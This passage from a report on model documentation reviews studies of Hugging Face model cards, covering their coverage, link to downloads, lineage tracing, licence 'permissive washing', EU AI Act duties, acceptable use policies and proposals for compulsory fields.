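Mamirov and colleagues chose 100 cards to cover a range of model types, sizes and uses, and found much better coverage. About 65 percent of the cards covered safety evaluation and about 60 percent covered bias and fairness, but many of these passages were superficial and were rated "mentioned only". Over 90 percent of cards covered technical topics such as model architecture, usually in detail. The two samples produced very different totals, but both had larger gaps on risks than on technical matters.

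Correctness is the hardest part to check. Almost none of the cards identified the test data, so Kadasi and colleagues ran the models on three public datasets. They concluded that about 88 percent of authors who reported a score had overstated their model's performance, but their evidence doesn't show this. The card authors might have used different datasets, and models often do worse on unfamiliar text, so an honest author's score could easily have been higher than the team's. A fair test would use the original data, which the card authors would first have to name.

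The table shows how far each study went:

| Study | Date of data | Sample | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | All models and datasets; 378 model and 321 dataset cards by hand | Existence, sections, match between title and content |
| Bhat and colleagues | 2022 | 50 Hub cards and 82 other documents | Presence of information, by hand |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 74,970 models | Existence, sections by keyword |
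| Yang and colleagues | March 2023 | 24,065 datasets | Existence, sections by title |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 2024 | 500 sentiment models | Level of detail, by hand; reported scores, on other test data |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 Hub cards | Level of detail |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models | Fields, by automatic extraction |

### Do fuller cards lead to more use?

Authors might put more work into cards if detailed cards brought their models more users. Liang and colleagues tested whether they do in an experiment in November 2022. They selected 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the team, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model, which took 40 minutes on average. The team then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after publication with those of 92 similar models whose cards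 they did not change.

The researchers published the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the second batch, of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), with no significant change in the control group. The larger first batch, of 26 models, showed no benefit, as downloads rose by 2.2 percent (−1.5 to 5.9) compared with 2.4 percent in the control group.

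Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch is unconvincing. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both publication dates, and should have affected the control models as well. The successful batch had only 16 models, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of the increase. Download counts are also noisy. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a program whose automated tests repeatedly download a small model that few people use. The experiment justifies a larger trial, but it doesn't establish that better cards attract users.

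Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, used far more data but did not run an experiment. They selected 66,909 models from a February 2026 snapshot of the Hub. Each was at least 180 days old and 300 MiB in size and had at least two likes. They compared the top 10 percent by downloads with the bottom 80 percent. The median card was 451 words long in the popular group and 234 in the other. The groups overlapped a great deal, and a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one only about 65 percent of the time. Card length was still the most useful of the 26 features in their best model for predicting popularity.

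A good card may attract users, or users' questions may prompt the owner to improve the card. A well-known company may also have a large audience and staff to write documentation. Wu and colleagues did not control for a developer's reputation beyond broad categories such as company or university. Schölzel found that models had more likes when their cards included a risk section, even in comparisons between versions of the same repository, but also warned against inferring cause and effect.

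The link between popularity and documentation seems to disappear among the most popular models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in governance-related keywords among the 500 most-downloaded models, while the developer's identity mattered more. This is compatible with the link across the whole Hub, which includes many experiments and abandoned uploads that were never meant for other users and often have no card. Among the most popular models, almost all have a card, and the remaining differences come largely from each developer's habits.

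The measures also differ, since a long card may contain a lot of code and little about risk. The link may also have weakened since 2022, when Liang and colleagues found limitations sections in 39 percent of the top 100 cards but only 22 percent of the top 1,000.

None of this research measured whether people used models more safely. A download doesn't show that anyone read the card, and a clear code example could also make a model easier to misuse. The 31 features that Wu and colleagues measured did not include a limitations section. They read 18 popular cards and found text on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12, but had no data on what readers did with it. To find out, researchers could give people cards with and without a specific warning, then record which model each person chose and whether they took the precaution the warning recommended.

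## How regulators, auditors and users can rely on the cards

Suppose a letting agency finds repair-triage on the Hub and wants to use it to sort its own tenants' messages. The agency needs to know where the model came from, whether the licence allows commercial use, what data the model was trained on and how it is likely to fail. The housing association's card can cover only the association's own fine-tuning. The agency has to trace everything earlier by following the `base_model` field to the card for base-7b, and from there to the training datasets and any older model.

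### Following the trail to the base model

A model's metadata often doesn't name the base model or dataset needed to trace its origins. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1.9 million models on the Hub in August 2025. Only 29.6 percent named a base model and 7.1 percent a training dataset. Some of the others had no base model because their developers had trained them from scratch. Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, searched specifically for compact and modified models. Of the 191,375 repositories they found in May 2026, 53.5 percent named the model they came from.

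Even when a card names its sources, readers may not be able to trace them. Jewitt and colleagues extracted 12,514 different dataset names from models' metadata but could match only 10,193 to datasets on the Hub, leaving nearly one in five unmatched. Family names such as Llama are also weak evidence of a model's source. An expert who reviewed 200 records of research papers for Lu and colleagues could place 79 percent in a model family, but found clear evidence of a single primary source in only 28 percent.

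The `base_model` field also leaves out other models that influenced training. Developers often train a model on text generated by another model, or use another model to grade its answers, and Chae and colleagues found that cards rarely disclose this in a standard way. If the association had used a commercial chatbot to label its messages as urgent or routine, repair-triage could have learned the chatbot's mistakes, but the field wouldn't list the chatbot because it isn't the base model.

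The agency should test repair-triage for the limitations listed in base-7b's card. The card doesn't show which faults repair-triage has, because fine-tuning can remove a fault or add a new one.

### What a licence label proves

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, but people who pass on a copy have to keep the licence text and copyright notices. Jewitt and colleagues use the term "permissive washing" for labelling something with such a licence without supplying these documents. They traced datasets on the Hub to the models trained on them and then to applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They then checked the cases where the dataset, model and application all had a permissive label:

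| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large developers did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, only seven had both documents. When a model did have both, applications built on it kept its copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases.

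Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence, which would leave the user with no permission. They add that they are not lawyers, and this is the worst case. The conditions apply to people who pass on a copy, and an owner who chose the label "apache-2.0" would probably find it hard to object when someone relied on it. The danger is greater when whoever chose the label doesn't own everything in the model. If the association deleted base-7b's notices, the agency couldn't tell who owned the base model or whether the association had the right to offer it under Apache 2.0. The audit didn't measure how often this happens, because the labels were assumed to be correct and only the documents were checked.

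The agency should therefore read the licence text in base-7b's own repository as well as the label on repair-triage. It should also save dated copies of both cards and licences, since their owners can edit or delete them. An auditor could later use these copies to see what the developers had stated when the agency made its decision.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions model cards in a recital, which explains the law but imposes no duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89*, developers of open-source AI components "should be encouraged" to adopt practices such as model cards and data sheets. The recital excludes general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and have their own binding rules.

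Those rules apply to the provider, the company or person that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Base-7b might well qualify. Repair-triage wouldn't, because it only sorts messages.

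Fine-tuning a general-purpose model rarely makes someone its provider. The Commission's threshold is one third of the computing used to train the original. If base-7b took 6 × 10^23 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^23. The association trained for 100 hours on eight chips. At 300 trillion operations per second per chip, that is about 9 × 10^20 operations, less than half a percent of the threshold. A developer who crossed the threshold would have to document only the changes and the new training data.

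The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text of the law as of July 2026, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
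- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

Providers of open-source models can skip the technical documentation and the information for other companies. To qualify, they need a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and they must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The Commission adds that they can't charge for the model. A good Hub card can help a provider qualify by supplying the information on architecture and use.

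The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open-source release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards*, written before the final text, criticised the exemption because developers can obtain it without releasing their datasets. The summary addresses part of this criticism but doesn't let anyone inspect the data.

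The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a *Model Documentation Form*. The form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Those companies should receive their items without asking, while authorities have to request theirs. Much of the completed form can therefore stay confidential, whereas anyone can read a public model's card on the Hub.

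The lists of required information in the European Union (2024) annex on technical documentation and the European Union's *Annex XII* are more specific than the Hub template:

| Subject | What the law or Commission requires | What the Hub template has |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Type, origin, selection, number of data points, and methods for detecting bias | One or two sentences, ideally with a link to a dataset card |
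| Computing and energy | Number of operations, training time and energy consumption | Hardware, hours and carbon emissions |
| Use in other products | Input and output formats, maximum input size, and the tools needed | Starter code and optional technical specifications |
| Forbidden uses | Any acceptable use policy | No separate heading; out-of-scope use is the closest |
| Public training summary | Main data collections and an account of other sources | No separate heading |

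The training summary has a fixed format. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, a provider can list large databases or archives by name and describe its other sources in prose. A card could link to the completed summary, but a sentence under "Training Data" can't replace it.

A Hub card alone is therefore not enough for any provider of a general-purpose model, even one that qualifies for the open-source exemption. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *TechOps* that existing templates don't fully meet the Act's requirements for technical documentation, and they published their own templates for data, models and applications. Article 53 requires no documentation from the association, because it isn't a provider of a general-purpose model.

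If base-7b qualifies for the exemption, its provider doesn't owe the letting agency any documentation, and the card may be all the agency gets. The agency may still have duties of its own, and if its system counted as high-risk, it would need more information about the model than most cards contain. CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

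### Which duties are in force

The duties in Article 53 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents and access to models, and can fine a provider €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

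Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced in August a dedicated channel where companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider. If base-7b's provider was required to give the agency documentation and refused, the agency could complain through this channel.

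### Can a card restrict how people use a model?

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the Hub in January 2026. Of these, 99.6 percent had a card, 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields and 85.0 percent had an explicit licence. Only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy, which states the uses the developer forbids.

A card can inform users but arguably can't bind them, because reading a description doesn't commit anyone to anything. An acceptable use policy sets rules, but it generally binds only people who have agreed to it. American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website links to without making users aware of them. The model's licence can also contradict the policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without restricting what the model is used for, so a separate page that forbids some uses may have no legal effect.

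Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, mostly use Apache 2.0, and their cards don't mention the usage policy that Alibaba publishes elsewhere. Chae and colleagues left this policy out of their count for that reason. Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the sample, so including it would have raised the share of models with a policy from 21.2 to about 40 percent, but few of the added policies would be likely to bind anyone.

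Their solution has three parts: a more detailed safety card, a standard acceptable use policy, and a revised Apache licence that incorporates the policy. The safety card has sections on:

- **Heritage:** the base model, and any other models that supplied training text, examples or feedback.
- **Alignment:** how the developer trained the model to behave safely, and whether people or other models judged its answers.
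- **Observed behaviour:** how the model responded to harmful requests, including indirect requests, role-play and gradual escalation, with the size and date of the test.
- **Gaps:** known failures and what the developer didn't test.
- **Modified versions:** a warning that the results apply only to this release, so anyone who fine-tunes the model has to test it again.

The heritage section would be useful for repair-triage because it would show whether a chatbot had labelled the messages. Most of the questions about harmful requests are barely relevant to a model that can only output "urgent" or "routine". A shorter version for narrow models would be more likely to get honest answers.

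The evidence for the new card is weaker than the percentages suggest. The figure for safety-specific fields appears to come from a search for keywords, some of which are common words. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so a mention of a model's "coding capabilities" could register in both categories. "Environment" counts towards environmental impact, even when it refers to a software environment. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that many safety sections contain only general warnings. Because their count is based on the words in the cards, it can't show how many developers tested their models for safety.

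The revised licence also conflicts with open-source norms. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely recognised definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that discriminate against particular fields of activity. A version of Apache 2.0 that forbids some uses would fail this test and might also endanger the exemption in Article 53, which requires a licence that allows people to use the model.

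Even a well-written restriction would be hard to enforce. Courts haven't settled whether copyright covers a model's weights, and a developer usually can't see what people do with weights they have downloaded. Chae and colleagues recognize these difficulties and suggest that sites such as the Hub could require users to acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, and could remove models with a record of misuse. These measures seem more practical than lawsuits, but nobody has shown that they reduce misuse.

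### The Zero Draft standard

A consortium led by NIST, the American government's standards institute, is preparing a common format for documenting models and datasets. Its "Zero Draft" is an early text meant as the basis for an international standard. The September 2025 version has separate templates for datasets and models, with more detailed extensions in appendices.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, compared these templates with the Hub's cards. They downloaded about 1.58 million README files but compared headings only in small samples. Of 39 very popular cards, 21 (54 percent) had at least one heading that resembled a heading in the draft's model template, as did 32 of 92 more typical cards (35 percent). The test was very lenient, since only a quarter of a single heading's length had to match, but it misses the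 same information when authors give it under a different heading, as many do.

The vocabulary comparison is less reliable. According to the paper, 28 words in the draft appear in no Hub card, including "base", "available", "benchmarks" and "capabilities". That can't be right, because these words are common in cards. The software must have dropped them, so there is no support for the paper's explanation that "reliability" is missing because it is an open research problem. It is more believable that "information" and "needed" were the two most frequent words on the Hub, probably because so many authors left in the placeholder "More Information Needed".

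Bajcsy and Keyrouz also tested whether models with cards closer to the draft had more downloads. The rank correlation was 0.33 for typical models, so similarity accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in download rank. For the most popular models, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.04.

One proposal is to update the card standard regularly to reflect what popular cards contain. This would keep the standard close to current practice, but it could leave out risks, as the Guidebook's template would have if it had been based only on popular cards.

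Following the Zero Draft wouldn't by itself satisfy EU law either. Article 53 presumes compliance only for providers who follow a harmonised European standard, and the Zero Draft isn't one.

### Should any fields be compulsory?

The case for compulsory fields is that developers have little reason to fill them in otherwise. Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation is expensive, may reveal commercial secrets and requires cooperation between teams that usually work separately. Developers also have to choose among several competing templates. Users of the most popular models don't seem to reward the effort either, judging by Chae and colleagues' download figures.

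To address this, Mamirov and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 core fields for high-impact models, in a machine-readable format. They don't think encouraging people to write better cards will solve the problem. They reject an immediate worldwide standard because governments would take too long to agree and might end up requiring very little.

The main argument against compulsory fields is that people may fill them in without providing useful information. Chae and colleagues cite research on nutrition labels and privacy notices, which often impose burdens without helping the people they were meant for, but reply that model cards have more expert readers. Many developers do have that expertise, but a letting agency is less likely to. McMillan-Major and colleagues' worry about inexperienced and poorly funded researchers also applies to compulsory fields.

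Hugging Face leaves most decisions about what cards contain to their authors. Its guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) helps developers work out which legal duties and exemptions apply to them, but it is not a policy position on compulsory card fields. According to Jewitt and colleagues, the company's licence policy requires a separate licence file, but the Hub doesn't enforce this, and 93.4 percent of the models in their collection had no such file.

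The best candidates for compulsory fields are therefore those the Hub could check automatically: the base model, the licence with its full text, and the training datasets. Authors would need the option to answer "none", "unknown" or "not disclosed", or some would invent an answer. These fields would have saved the letting agency much of its search. Compulsory fields would work badly for bias and risks, because a program can't tell whether anyone ran a test.
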